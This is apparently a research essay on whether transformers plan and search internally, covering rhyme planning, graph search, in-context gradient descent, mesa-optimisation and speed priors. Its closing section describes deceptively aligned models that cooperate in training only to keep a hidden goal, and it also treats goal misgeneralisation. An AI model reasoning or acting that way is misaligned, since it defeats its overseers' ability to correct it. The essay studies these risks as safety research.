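In Gemma-3-27B, five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 copy the rhyme information to the newline, and later positions get it mainly from there. In the other models, they get it from the rhyming word itself. Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the newline had strong effects in Gemma-3-27B, and in Gemma2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test. Size alone does not explain the difference, since a Llama model with 70 billion parameters lacks the mechanism. These percentages come from only five pairs of couplets. The prompts already contained the first words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", so the experiment tested where the models get the rhyme but not how they choose to begin the line.

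In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) looked for a plan at the newline in four models with at most 2.6 billion parameters. When he injected the word "around" there in Gemma 2 2B, it became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme at the end hardly changed. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out."

This failure could have occurred because the features were chosen for the wrong reason, so Jacopin also replaced all the activations at the newline with those from a poem that differed only in the rhyming word just before it. The other poem's rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines with this patch and in four without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This makes it unlikely that the model had a usable plan at the newline. It could still have prepared for the rhyme early by using the original rhyming word, which the patch left in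 place.

### How many steps a planned rhyme takes

The model does not have to work out in advance all six words between the newline and "rabbit". In the graph for Claude, the sound of "it" leads to "rabbit", "rabbit" leads to a comparison, and a comparison leads to "like". A longer line would not need more than these three links. Choosing "an" before "accountant" takes two links, from the description to the profession and from the profession to the article.

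A link may take several layers, but the available measurements suggest the number is modest. Maar and colleagues steered Gemma2 9B toward a new rhyme at the newline in layer 27. Two attention heads in layers 30 and 31 carried the rhyme to later positions, and the feedforward parts of layers 30 to 39 turned it into predictions of particular words. In four examples, patching just these two heads reproduced 59 to 93 per cent of the steering's effect on the choice between two continuations. Using a stored rhyme therefore took about a dozen layers.

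If a plan forms in a late layer at the newline, later tokens have few layers left to use it. The words already written in the line partly make up for this, much as a chain of thought would. After "His hunger was like a starving", an animal is a likely next word, so finding "rabbit" takes less computation than it did at the newline.

### One retrieval or several steps of lookahead

Most of the evidence fits a model that retrieves a rhyme sound, or a word with that sound that suits the subject, once and can then use it at every later token. The two heads in Gemma2 9B attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but usually affect the next word only near the end of the second line. Most of the open models take the rhyme directly from the first line when producing later words, so they may not store a separate plan. Even Claude's choice of "like" could come from a learned association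 between animals and comparisons, without any calculation of the words in between.

The evidence for lookahead comes mainly from Claude. Its use of "like" depends on a word three places later, and replacing that word changes the structure of the sentence. Claude also had two candidate words active at once, which led to different sentences. It usually produced a sensible line leading to "green" as well, which is harder to explain as a habit of rhyming because "green" did not rhyme. Working back from a goal to the words that should precede it resembles the backward chaining of the network that climbed trees.

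The resemblance holds for only one or two steps. In a star graph, where several fine-tuned models failed beyond three to five steps, one wrong link makes the answer wrong. Many different lines of verse can end in "rabbit", and the model can change course after every word. The experiments on Claude are good evidence that a future word can shape earlier ones, but they do not show the model working through a series of choices that depend on one another before it starts the line.

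A stricter test would keep the distance to the rhyme constant and vary how many later choices must fit together for the first word to be right, for instance by fixing the metre and limiting which words are allowed. If the model retrieves a target only once, it should succeed less often as more choices have to fit together.

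## Whether the learned solutions count as search

Whether a network that finds paths or plays chess has learned to search depends on the method it learned and on what counts as search. Programs usually do these tasks by searching, so it's natural to suppose that a network does too.

### The cases side by side

The second column of the table gives the steps that a person or an ordinary program would take.

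| Problem | Steps of the obvious method | Solution found | Evidence | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light switch | One per symbol | Count the presses and take the remainder | Indirect: errors at unusual counts | Rare counts, longer sequences |
| Walker between walls | One per move | Find the last visit to a wall, add later moves | Weak: attention patterns | Longer sequences |
| Orderings of three or five objects | One per permutation | Tree of composed moves, sometimes with a parity count | Good: probes, patching and attention agree | Beyond about the training length |
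| Sums in language models | One per column | Digit rules, rough sizes, positions on circles | Strong for the parts, weak for how they combine | No method found for numbers of any length |
| Path in a mixed graph | One per edge, up to 20 | Merging reachable sets | Good: tests of each link | Lookaheads well above those in training |
| Path in a tree | One per edge | Climbing from the goal, stored pieces of path, a guess | Strong up to five edges | Longer paths rely on the pieces and the guess |
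| Star graph with fixed branch length | One per edge | Tracing back from the goal | Weak: attention and types of error | Four edges in a small transformer, six in GPT-4o |
| Chess move | About 27,000 lines for three half-moves | Some lookahead mixed with pattern recognition | Good for three half-moves in selected puzzles | Some sacrifices, one immediate checkmate |
| Othello board | One per move, up to 60 | Many local rules | Fair: clear rules, small effect when removed | Single rules misfire until others correct them |
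| Rhyme | One per word of the line | Retrieving a rhyme early | Strong in Claude 3.5 Haiku, mixed in open models | No planned word found in about half the poems |

Counting presses, composing moves in a tree and merging reachable sets are exact parallel algorithms, although every trained network carried out its algorithm imperfectly. The permutation networks that also count parity mix exact and heuristic methods, because their rule for the rest of the ordering seems to be brittle. The network that climbs trees is also a mixture, since it combines an exact climb with a guess about non-leaf vertices. OthelloGPT is the clearest example of a bag of heuristics.

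Addition in language models is hard to classify because a rule about digits can also be described as a position on a circle, and a sum that several tasks share may still come from memorised cases. Chess is also hard to classify because nobody has separated lookahead from the recognition of long patterns. A model that retrieves a rhyme once may not need an algorithm to do so.

### What counts as search

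Explicit search means generating candidate options, evaluating them and selecting one. For example, a route planner might list several routes, add up the travel time of each and choose the fastest.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) similarly defines an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimiser, because it runs no such search. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger called the definition very mechanistic and contrasted it with accounts such as Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which attributes goals to a system when that helps predict its behaviour.

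This definition is stricter than that of explicit search because it requires a represented objective, but looser because it doesn't require comparing several candidates. Hubinger and his co-authors count learning algorithms as optimisers because these algorithms search through possible weights, even though gradient descent only improves one set of weights repeatedly.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" warns that a system that searches internally can have its own objective. It calls a trained network that is itself an optimiser a mesa-optimiser. Training selects the network for its score on the training objective, but the network chooses its actions by its internal objective, and the two may agree only on the training data. For example, suppose an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Its internal objective could be "reach a door" or "reach something red". In a maze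 with blue doors and other red objects, an agent with the second objective would competently go to the wrong place.

Hubinger and colleagues expected search to be most useful in varied environments, and illustrated this with a simple model. Training has a total optimisation power P, measured in bits, where one bit is enough to halve the set of remaining options. The environment has N situations, each of which needs its own policy. If producing a network that applies x bits of optimisation in each situation costs training f(x) bits, the total applied to each situation is

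(P − f(x))/N + x.

Suppose P is 1,000 and f(x) is 50x, so x can be at most 20. With ten situations, heuristics alone (x = 0) provide 100 bits for each situation, while devoting everything to search provides 20. With 1,000 situations, heuristics provide one bit for each and search still provides 20.

However, path-merging also operates on the particular graph in the prompt, and it adapts to new graphs without ranking options. A varied environment therefore favours computation on each specific case, but that computation need not be search.

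The same paper suggested that a plain network trained by trial and error to play chess well would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. Ruoss and colleagues' transformer doesn't quite test this idea, because it learned by imitating Stockfish. Its strong play also doesn't show whether it searches internally.

### Applying the definition

Path-merging has an explicit goal, because the prompt names the goal vertex, but it does not evaluate a set of candidates. It computes every reachable set, including those not needed to answer the question, and never ranks paths.

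On a generous reading, the start's neighbours are the candidates, and the objective is 1 if the goal is in a neighbour's set and 0 if it isn't. But on that reading an image classifier would also be searching, since it scores several labels and picks the one with the highest score. Hubinger and his co-authors say that image classifiers are not, in general, optimisers. Likewise, the scores that a language model gives to all possible next tokens can't count as an internal search, because every language model produces them, whatever its earlier layers do.

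Tracing back from the goal of a star graph also involves no choice, because only one edge leads into each vertex on a branch. Xu and colleagues suspect that the two-branch network they studied tests one branch and falls back on the other, which would be closer to search, but they did not check this by changing the network's activations.

Chess comes closest to meeting the definition. Leela's policy network scores many moves in parallel, and later moves in more than one line can affect its choice. But there is no evidence that the network computes where each line leads and compares the results by a common standard. The preference for safe play that Sandmann and colleagues describe might be part of such a standard, but it could equally be a bias that lowers the scores of sacrifices directly.

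Whether a chess program contains an optimiser also depends on what one counts as part of the program. In Ruoss and colleagues' system, a small program compares the network's predictions for each legal move. The network and this small program together satisfy the definition, even if the network alone does not.

When Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the couplet about the carrot, it had two candidate endings active, "rabbit" and "habit". This would count as search only if the model also evaluated them against some objective, such as fitting both the rhyme and the sense. The association between carrots and rabbits could make "rabbit" stronger without any evaluation, and the experiments don't show which happened.

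### From shortcuts to the absence of search

These cases suggest an argument that transformers do not search within a single forward pass:

1. A step-by-step problem can have a solution that a fixed number of layers carries out without search.
2. In the networks that researchers have examined, training found solutions of this kind.
3. One forward pass has too few serial steps for a useful search.
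4. Other transformers, including large language models, work like the networks examined.

The constructions for automata and graphs prove that such solutions exist, at least for inputs of limited length. Several trained networks have learned such solutions, but many of their tasks don't require search. A switch or a sum has only one correct next state, so a network that tracks it without generating options is little evidence about tasks that require a choice. Path-merging is much better evidence, because finding a path requires choosing between routes. The question is unresolved for chess, where search would be most useful.

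The claim about serial steps rests on a confusion between the length of a search and its breadth. A network could evaluate 30 chess moves in parallel and select one within a few layers. Its depth limits how far ahead it can follow each move, but it can still look far ahead if it combines stretches of path. In Ma and Sojoudi's construction, each added layer doubles the lookahead, and they suggest that this helps explain why the search horizons of trained transformers depend on depth.

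Generalizing to other transformers is the weakest step in the argument. Most of the well-understood networks are small and learned a single task, while a large language model has many more layers and was trained on far more kinds of problems. The cases do refute the common inference that a network must be searching if it solves a problem people solve by searching, but they don't establish that no transformer searches.

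### Layers that carry out optimisation steps

A transformer that optimises something within one forward pass would be a counterexample to the general conclusion. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues report several such transformers. They trained transformers to predict the next item in sequences where a hidden rule produces each item from the one before. Each sequence had a new rule, so the network had to infer it from the items seen so far.

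In a version with single numbers, the rule multiplies each item by an unknown factor Φ. A natural way to estimate Φ is to minimise the squared error on the items already seen,

L(Φ) = ½ · sum of (s_(t+1) − Φ · s_t)².

Gradient descent starts with a guess for Φ and repeatedly moves it in the direction that lowers L. For the sequence 1, 2, 4, starting from Φ = 0 with a step size of 0.1, Φ rises to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75. The corresponding predictions for the next item are 4, 6 and 7, which approach the correct answer, 8.

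One attention layer can carry out one of these steps. The first prediction can be written as

0.1 · [2 · (1 · 4) + 4 · (2 · 4)] = 4.

Each earlier pair of neighbours contributes its second number, weighted by the product of its first number and the current number, 4. Attention computes this weighted sum if it omits the usual conversion of scores into weights that add up to one, a simplification called linear attention. To form the pairs, the network must first copy each item to the position after it, and von Oswald and colleagues found that the first layer of ordinary transformers learned to do this.

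The evidence is strongest for a single layer of linear attention, whose trained weights matched one step of gradient descent almost exactly. Deeper networks learned a more complicated procedure, which lowered the error from layer to layer while also transforming the inputs so that a step would get closer to the best answer. In ordinary transformers with three and seven layers, the prediction error fell with sequence length almost exactly as it did for three and seven steps of a procedure that the researchers had built and tuned to perform as well as possible, not to imitate the networks. Probes also predicted the next item better in later layers. The evidence for ordinary transformers is less direct, though, because a different procedure could produce similar errors.

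The researchers also gave the trained networks a new kind of task, a list of questions and answers in the form x1, y1, x2, y2. The networks improved with more examples, but less than they could have. This fits the proposed mechanism, in which the copying layer pairs every item with the next. It therefore also pairs each answer with the unrelated question that follows, which adds false examples to the estimate.

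Whether such a network counts as searching depends on the definition. It doesn't perform explicit search as defined above, because it doesn't generate options and select one. It does look through possible values of Φ for one with a low error, as the definition of an optimiser requires. It's doubtful whether the network has an explicit objective, because its weights encode a rule for lowering the error and no layer has to compute the error itself. von Oswald and colleagues regard their networks as a concrete toy model of mesa-optimisation, and accept that more work is needed outside their controlled setting.

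This finding refutes the claim that one forward pass can't contain an optimisation procedure. It is less relevant to the safety concern, because the networks optimise a small predictive model rather than a plan of action, and their internal objective is close to the training objective.

### Later work on the optimisation claim

Even a single layer of linear attention doesn't always learn to perform gradient descent. In *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) proved that, with specially chosen starting weights, such a layer learns to perform one step of gradient descent if the first item of each sequence comes from a suitable distribution, such as a normal distribution centred on zero. Otherwise, it generally learns to do something else. Even one step of gradient descent may not be enough to recover the rule behind the sequence, and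 the layer fails to do so when the first item comes from a standard normal distribution.

The extension to language models is more doubtful. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) proposed that language models use similar mechanisms for in-context learning, the ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt without any change to their weights. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, objected that the supporting experiments trained networks specifically to learn from examples. The construction also needs matrices in which over 99.99 per cent of the entries are zero, whereas a far smaller share are zero in LLaMa-7B, an early Meta language model.

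They also pointed out that the order of the examples doesn't affect gradient descent on the whole set, while a language model's answers change when the examples in its prompt are reordered. Shen and colleagues confirmed this difference in LLaMa-7B with eight examples in ten orders. The result is evidence against an exact match with this form of gradient descent, but it doesn't rule out every internal optimisation procedure. Shen's group concludes that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis. The sequence models of von Oswald's group partly address the objection because they were trained only to predict the next item, but their data were still synthetic. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) also says it is unclear whether findings from simplified models carry over to standard transformers.

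*The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites experiments in which transformers trained to fit lines to examples failed when the examples came from a different distribution. The paper takes this as a sign of memorisation, since exact least squares would not fail this way. But gradient descent with a fixed step size can fail too. If the sequence in the example above is 10, 20, 40 instead of 1, 2, 4, the same step of 0.1 raises Φ from 0 to 100, and further steps make it worse.

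*Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) has a theorem in which the trained transformer works on unfamiliar data only if the spread of the data stays within a range set by the step size. A transformer that fails outside that range is therefore not computing exact least squares, but it may still be running an optimisation procedure tuned to its training data.

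### Pursuing a goal without searching

A network that contains no search may still pursue a goal consistently. The Alignment Forum post *malign generalization without internal search* describes an agent that only matches situations to actions. It lands a spacecraft on a pad that is always red in training. The agent fires its thrusters one way if red ground lies to the left, fires them the other way if red ground lies to the right, and descends if red ground is directly below. Although it compares no plans, it will steer skilfully into a nearby red crater if the real pad is blue.

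In the comments, Hubinger replied that this is still optimisation, with an objective that changes from case to case, and that such an objective would be fairly easy to read from the network. The post's author answered that any system can be given an objective after the fact. For example, a calculator could be said to maximise the probability of its own output, but that adds nothing to an account of how it works. Hubinger also thought, though he was unsure, that capabilities robust enough to be dangerous would need search. The post allows for complicated subroutines, some of which may search, so it gives only a weak example of a highly capable agent that never searches.

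The disagreement about search matters less if the concern is how a network behaves. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues distinguish an agent whose skills fail in new conditions from one that stays skilful but pursues the wrong goal. Their main example is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent trained to collect a coin may learn to head for the end of the level instead. This failure can be described without saying whether the agent searches. Hubinger and colleagues themselves note that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective. Showing that a network relies on heuristics therefore removes one reason to expect it to have a goal of its own, but doesn't show that the network is safe.

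### Search in written steps

A transformer can also search across many forward passes, as the graph networks did when they wrote out a depth-first search. The transformer in *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* similarly spreads repeated optimisation steps over its written output. Hubinger and colleagues had expected optimisers to be more likely in models that can save and recall intermediate results. Even a strong argument against search within one pass would therefore not rule out search in a model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

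A written search is easier to inspect than one hidden in activations when the text contains the steps the model depends on, as it does when a network reads its list of visited vertices to continue. But a written account can be misleading. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, described carrying a 1 in an addition, but its internal computation did not use that step.

Another difficulty is that training can teach a model to produce the result of a search without writing out the steps. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) found that success at this varied with the task and training method, even for simple counting automata. The paper gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that trained its network to match the move probabilities from its own tree search. The improved network then guided a stronger search in the next round.

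After such training, one forward pass can produce a move that previously took many simulated games to find. The network may have learned patterns that predict the search's result, a parallel method that computes it, or some lookahead of its own, so this ability doesn't show that the pass contains a smaller copy of the search.

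## Whether the shortcuts are evidence of a speed prior

Trained transformers often replace a long chain of steps with a few layers of parallel work. These shortcuts are limited evidence that training has a speed prior, a preference for programs that need less computation, because "less computation" has several meanings and the experiments mainly test one of them. A speed prior would matter for AI safety because some researchers hope that pressure towards fast computation would make deceptive reasoning less likely.

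### Schmidhuber's speed prior

A prior assigns weights to hypotheses before any data arrive. In Solomonoff's theory of prediction, the hypotheses are computer programs, and a program n bits long gets the weight 2^(−n). Running time doesn't affect the weight, and no computer can calculate the resulting predictions exactly. In *The Speed Prior*, Schmidhuber (2002) proposed a computable alternative that penalises slow programs as well as long ones.

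*The New AI* defines the speed prior with a coin-tossing procedure. A computer runs a program whose bits come from coin tosses, with an initial allowance of one instruction. Whenever the program exceeds its allowance, another toss decides whether the allowance doubles or the run ends, so a program that takes twice as long is half as likely to finish. Each new bit the program reads also halves the allowance, so a longer program is less likely both because more tosses must come out right and because its allowance shrinks.

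Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, show that the prior probability of a string x is, up to a constant factor, the sum of

2^(−2|p|) / t(p, x)

over all programs p that compute x, where t(p, x) is the number of steps p takes. They also propose a variant that counts length only once, with terms of the form 2^(−|p|) / t(p, x).

Suppose one program has 20 bits and takes 1,000 steps, while another has 25 bits and takes ten steps. Solomonoff's prior gives the shorter program 32 times as much weight. The variant gives the faster program about three times as much, because its hundredfold saving in time outweighs the factor of 32. Under Schmidhuber's own formula for the speed prior, the five extra bits reduce the faster program's weight by a factor of 1,024, so the slower program gets about ten times as much weight because it is shorter.

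Both versions have the two properties that justify calling them speed priors. The total weight of everything that takes longer than t steps to compute is at most proportional to 1/t, and the share contributed by programs much slower than the fastest shrinks towards zero as the data grow. Filan and colleagues also prove that predictions based on their variant make only a logarithmic number of errors on any deterministic sequence that a program can compute in polynomial time. A speed prior that includes length can therefore generalise well.

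These priors began as hypotheses about where data come from. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* supposes that some process with limited resources computes our universe, so histories that take a lot of computation are unlikely. It predicts that apparently random events, such as the decay of a neutron, follow from a short, fast program that nobody has found yet. A speed prior in neural network training would instead mean that training ends at fast programs more often than at slow ones that fit the data equally well.

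### Depth, total work and length of description

Writers on AI alignment use "speed prior" for a family of preferences. Hubinger includes preferences for circuits with fewer gates, for circuits with fewer layers of gates, and for programs that take fewer steps, on average or in the worst case. He also includes mixtures of these with a preference for short programs. The table compares some methods for finding whether a light is on after 100 switch symbols, with each update, combination, addition or look-up counted as one operation.

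| Method | Serial rounds | Total operations | What the description has to contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One symbol at a time | 100 | 100 | A rule with four cases |
| Pairing | 7 | 99 | A rule with four cases and the pattern of pairing |
| Counting presses | 8 | 100 | Addition and a list of 101 remainders |
| Table of all sequences | 1 | 1 | 2^100 entries |

Pairing has far less serial depth than the step-by-step method but does about the same total work. The step-by-step method has the shortest description. The table of all sequences is fastest only if a look-up counts as one operation. A circuit whose gates each read two inputs would need about 100 rounds just to combine the table's entries.

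Computational shortcuts reduce serial depth, so they could at most be evidence of a bias toward low depth. On tasks that have both a sequential and a shallow solution, researchers have found full or partial shallow solutions inside trained transformers. The argument for the bias is that if training did not favor low depth, sequential solutions should have turned up as well.

### When only one solution fits

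This reasoning works only if the network had enough layers for the sequential solution, and usually it did not. At one step per layer, Li and colleagues' 12-layer models could not have composed 100 permutations, and Saparov and colleagues' six-layer networks could not have looked 20 edges ahead. Any network that succeeds at such a task must work partly in parallel, whether training favours low depth, high depth or neither, so its success is not evidence of either preference.

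The six-layer network that Brinkmann and colleagues trained on trees is more informative because it had enough layers to solve short paths sequentially. It did so by climbing one edge per layer, although merging reachable sets in parallel can cover eight edges in four layers. It relied on parallel work only for paths too long to climb in the layers it had.

That pattern suggests a limit on depth rather than a preference for speed. But it comes from a single network, and climbing a tree is unusually easy to learn because every vertex has only one parent. A preference for low depth might exist but be too weak to outweigh how easy climbing is to learn.

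### No charge for running time

Training also doesn't directly reward an ordinary transformer for finishing early. For a given input length, the transformer does the same matrix multiplications whether the answer is ready after two layers or 12. Residual connections let later layers pass on a finished answer almost unchanged, but the computer still has to run those layers.

The training loss measures prediction errors. Many researchers add weight decay, a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, but neither term measures computation time. Weight decay might discourage a network from using layers it doesn't need, since a layer whose weights are all zero contributes nothing. It might equally favour spreading the work over many layers with small weights. Designers can penalise computation time explicitly, for instance by adding a penalty for each extra pass through a looped block,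 but the experiments on shortcuts did not.

This is a good reason to doubt a strong speed prior, but it does not rule out a weak one. Training can favour some solutions over others even when no term in the loss distinguishes between them. A preference for low depth would have to arise indirectly, from the starting weights, the architecture or the path gradient descent takes.

### More work and unused shortcuts

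A preference for low depth can also conflict with a preference for less total work. To find the ordering after each of 100 permutations, the associative scan performs 573 compositions and the sequential method performs 99. If running time is proportional to the number of compositions, the scan is the slower program in Schmidhuber's sense. If the two programs are also equally long, either of the two formulas above would favour the sequential method by a factor of nearly six.

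Training also did not consistently minimise depth. Models trained on permutations of three objects (S3) used a scan, although a solution with a fixed number of layers exists. The networks that merged paths often joined smaller sets than they could have. Many of Liu and colleagues' deeper networks never mastered the light-switch problem, which a single layer can solve.

These cases weigh against the claim that training selects for the shallowest solution. They are compatible with a weaker tendency to stop adding depth once the network has solved the task, though the failures on the light switch task need another explanation. Whether training produces a fast solution seems to depend heavily on how easy that solution is to learn.

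### When a longer solution is easier to learn

Researchers can use written solutions to compare efficiency and ease of learning directly, because they can choose which steps the training data contain. In *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning*, Alberghi, Demyanenko and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to find the path with the lowest total weight through a graph by imitating different written procedures. Their graphs had up to seven layers of vertices, with up to six vertices in each inner layer and a weight from 1 to 5 on each edge.

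Take a small graph in which the edges S→A, S→B, B→C and C→G cost 1 each, and A→C costs 3. The task is to get from S to G. The efficient procedure goes through the graph layer by layer and keeps only the cheapest route to each vertex:

- SA costs 1, SB costs 1, SAC costs 4, SBC costs 2, SBCG costs 3.

The depth-first procedure follows one route to the end before it tries another:

- SA costs 1, SAC costs 4, SACG costs 5, SB costs 1, SBC costs 2, SBCG costs 3.

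Both give the right answer, but the depth-first version takes one more step because it continues from C before finding the lower-weight route to it. Across the random graphs, layer-by-layer solutions averaged 33 steps and depth-first solutions 58. The researchers trained three-layer transformers with 28.5 million parameters from scratch on one kind of solution at a time, using the same total number of training tokens for each.

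The networks trained on depth-first solutions found the lowest-weight path in new graphs more often, even though their training data contained about a third fewer graphs, since each example was longer. The gap was wider when Alberghi and colleagues gave both kinds of network about 200,000 graphs. Networks trained without written steps did not learn a rule that worked on large new graphs.

Length alone does not explain the advantage. In one control, the researchers wrote every step of the efficient solution twice, which raised the average to 65 steps and made accuracy slightly worse. In another, they repeated steps at random. A network trained on these solutions tended to get stuck in loops when it always chose the most probable next token, writing 231 steps on average and finding the optimal path only 18 per cent of the time. When it chose tokens with some randomness, it wrote 74 steps on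 average and found the optimal path 81 per cent of the time.

The researchers' explanation is that depth-first steps are easier to predict. Each step usually extends the path just written, while the layer-by-layer procedure keeps jumping between paths. Networks trained on depth-first solutions gave a higher average probability to the tokens they wrote. This probability was lowest after training on solutions that explored the available paths in random order. These solutions averaged 43 steps and led to the worst accuracy of the three, so longer solutions were not always better.

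The comparison is confounded because the layer-by-layer solutions took the paths within a layer in random order, and no network can learn to predict a random choice. Alberghi and colleagues mention this as a possible source of the gap, but none of their five kinds of solution removed the confound. An efficient procedure with a fixed order might have been just as easy to learn as the depth-first one.

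The study also concerns steps written over many forward passes, so it gives no direct evidence about depth within a single pass. The researchers supplied the procedures, so the networks did not have to find one themselves. The results are best read as a counterexample to a general rule that networks learn efficient procedures most easily.

### The case for a bias towards low depth

Some evidence does support such a bias. Li and colleagues' parity-associative models learned parity, which needs only a few layers, before they learned the full ordering. On long sequences, some of Zhang and Li's networks never learned much beyond parity.

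Training could also favour parity simply because learning it lowers the loss quickly. A model that guesses among the six orderings of three objects has a loss of log2(6), or about 2.58 bits, at each position. Knowing the parity leaves three orderings and reduces the loss by one bit at every position, or 100 bits over the sequence. To save as much by tracking the exact ordering, the model would have to get about the first 39 positions right. And the associative models did not learn parity first.

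The evidence on image classifiers is more direct. Galanti, Galanti and Ben-Shaul (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias Towards Depth Minimization in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how early a network separates its classes. At each layer, they averaged the activations of the training images in each class, then assigned each image to the class with the nearest average. They define the network's effective depth as the first layer at which this rule makes almost no errors.

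They trained convolutional networks, a standard design for images, on small photographs from ten classes. In networks with eight or more hidden layers, the rule was almost 100 per cent accurate from the eighth layer onwards, however many layers followed. Experiments with handwritten digits and pictures of clothing showed the same pattern. If training had no bias towards any particular depth, one might expect deeper networks to spread the work over all their layers.

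Random labels increased the effective depth. In a ten-layer network trained on handwritten digits, making 2 per cent of the labels random raised it from 5 to 10, with the rule's permitted error set at 1 per cent. On the photographs, making 10 or 25 per cent of the labels random raised it only from 5 to 6, with a permitted error of 2 per cent. The networks seem to have used more layers when the data were harder to fit.

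This is evidence of a tendency to finish early, but Galanti and colleagues caution that the effective depth need not be the lowest possible. Their measure shows where the classes become easy to separate, not how the network separates them. Their networks were also not transformers, and image classification offers no obvious choice between sequential and parallel solutions.

Transformers sometimes keep improving their answers to harder tasks into the last layers. Leela's chess network improved most in its last three layers, while in Llama3-8B the answers to arithmetic problems became readable about halfway through. A bias towards low depth may have little effect when a task benefits from every available layer, as chess probably does.

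### Simplicity, discovery and training signal

A preference for simple solutions could produce much of the same evidence. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (2019) reports that gradient descent on deep linear models, which are simplified networks, tends towards sparse solutions because it learns incrementally. *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* (2026) finds in a theoretical analysis that training with noise makes a network's units line up along a few directions, so the network behaves like a much narrower one.

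*Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization* (Galanti, Gupte and colleagues, 2022) found that training with small batches and weight decay favours weight matrices of low rank, which have fewer independent directions. The effect required weight decay and was stronger with smaller batches, higher learning rates or more weight decay. These results concern the size or complexity of what a network learns, and none implies a preference for fewer serial steps.

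In an ordinary transformer, a preference for simple solutions is hard to distinguish from a preference for shallow ones, because each layer has its own weights. A program can store the rule for one step and repeat it 99 times, but a transformer that takes one step per layer has to store the rule in 99 places. A tree of pairs needs it in only seven, so a preference for short descriptions would favour the shallow solution even if time did not matter. A looped network can reuse a single copy of the rule, so it can help distinguish the two preferences.

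Gradient descent also has to be able to find a solution, however short or fast it is. Xu and colleagues' language models could carry out longer backward searches than they could discover when trained on final answers. If a shallow solution has many useful intermediate stages, training may reach it more often for that reason rather than because it is shallow. In Wang, Nichani and colleagues' analysis, for example, the layers learn one after another, so training builds shallow computations first.

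A shortage of useful training signal could also look like a preference for speed. The Clever Hans cheat on star graphs, for example, is shallow and improves predictions immediately, so a network might learn it for either reason.

### An experiment that could tell them apart

A better test would give the network more layers than either solution needs. For example, researchers could train 16-layer transformers to compose eight permutations of five objects. The sequential method takes seven rounds of composition and the tree takes three, so both should fit. There are about 4 × 10^16 possible sequences, far too many to memorise. Five objects are a better choice than three because no constant-depth method is known for composing permutations of five.

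The researchers would first have to check that training can produce both solutions, which they could do by adding temporary targets at intermediate layers. For the sequential solution, the targets would be the orderings after two, three, four permutations and so on. For the tree, they would be the joint effects of two, four and eight neighbouring permutations. The number of examples needed for each solution would roughly measure how easily training finds it with these targets.

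Researchers would then train many networks without intermediate targets and use prefix patching to see which solution each one learned. They would start another group of networks with the sequential solution, remove the targets, and continue training. Repeating both experiments with shared weights would separate a preference for low depth from a preference for short descriptions.

| Explanation | Networks trained from scratch | Networks that start with the sequential solution |
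|---|---|---|
| Too few layers caused the shortcuts | Sequential solutions appear in some runs | Most keep it |
| Training favours low depth | Mostly trees, with or without shared weights | They drift towards trees |
| Training favours short descriptions | Mostly trees with separate weights, more sequential solutions with shared weights | They drift towards trees mainly with separate weights |
| Training finds whatever is easiest to reach | Mostly the solution that needed fewer examples | Most keep it |

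The test must compare networks with equal accuracy and loss. Seven approximate steps in sequence may accumulate more error than three, and training would then favour the tree because it is more accurate. The test should also vary the labels, since a label after every permutation helps training more than a single label at the end. If trees still dominated when the sequential solution was equally accurate and at least as easy to learn, that would be good evidence of a bias towards low depth.

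### Speed and deception

The hope for AI safety is that a speed prior would make deceptive alignment less likely. A deceptively aligned model has a goal of its own, understands that it is in training, and does what the training objective requires so that training will not change that goal. Besides working out how to do the task, such a model has to work out why it should cooperate, a step that a model pursuing the intended objective can skip. If training favoured the faster of two programs with the same behaviour, it should favour the honest one.

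However, the deceptive program may have a shorter description, because it can store a very simple goal and work out the training objective when needed, while the honest program has to store the objective itself. Which program gets more weight then depends on how the prior trades length against time. In the variant by Filan and colleagues, taking 10 per cent longer reduces a program's weight only as much as adding 0.14 bits to its length. A deceptive program that is one bit shorter would therefore get more weight unless it took more than twice as long as the honest one, or more than four times as long under Schmidhuber's original formula.

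A stronger penalty on time creates other problems. Hubinger gives the example of learning how spheres bounce in a box. If spheres in the training data collide only with their near neighbours, the fastest program checks only for those collisions, and it will fail when the spheres start to mix. A strong enough penalty favours memorised answers, which are no use on new inputs. A model with memory might also work out once that it should cooperate and store that conclusion, so that deception would take much less time.

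A preference for low depth is an even less reliable safeguard, because a transformer can do extra reasoning in parallel with its main task. This adds no depth unless the answer has to wait for the result. The associative scan shows that a network can save depth while doing much more total work. Even if the shortcuts did reveal a bias towards low depth, they wouldn't show that training discourages every kind of unnecessary reasoning.

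Hubinger also replies that when a model searches for an algorithm and then runs it, the total time includes both steps, so the fastest search over algorithms does not generally find the fastest algorithm. Suppose a traveller can find a 20-minute route in one minute or a ten-minute route in 15 minutes. The slower route gets the traveller there sooner, in 21 minutes rather than 25.

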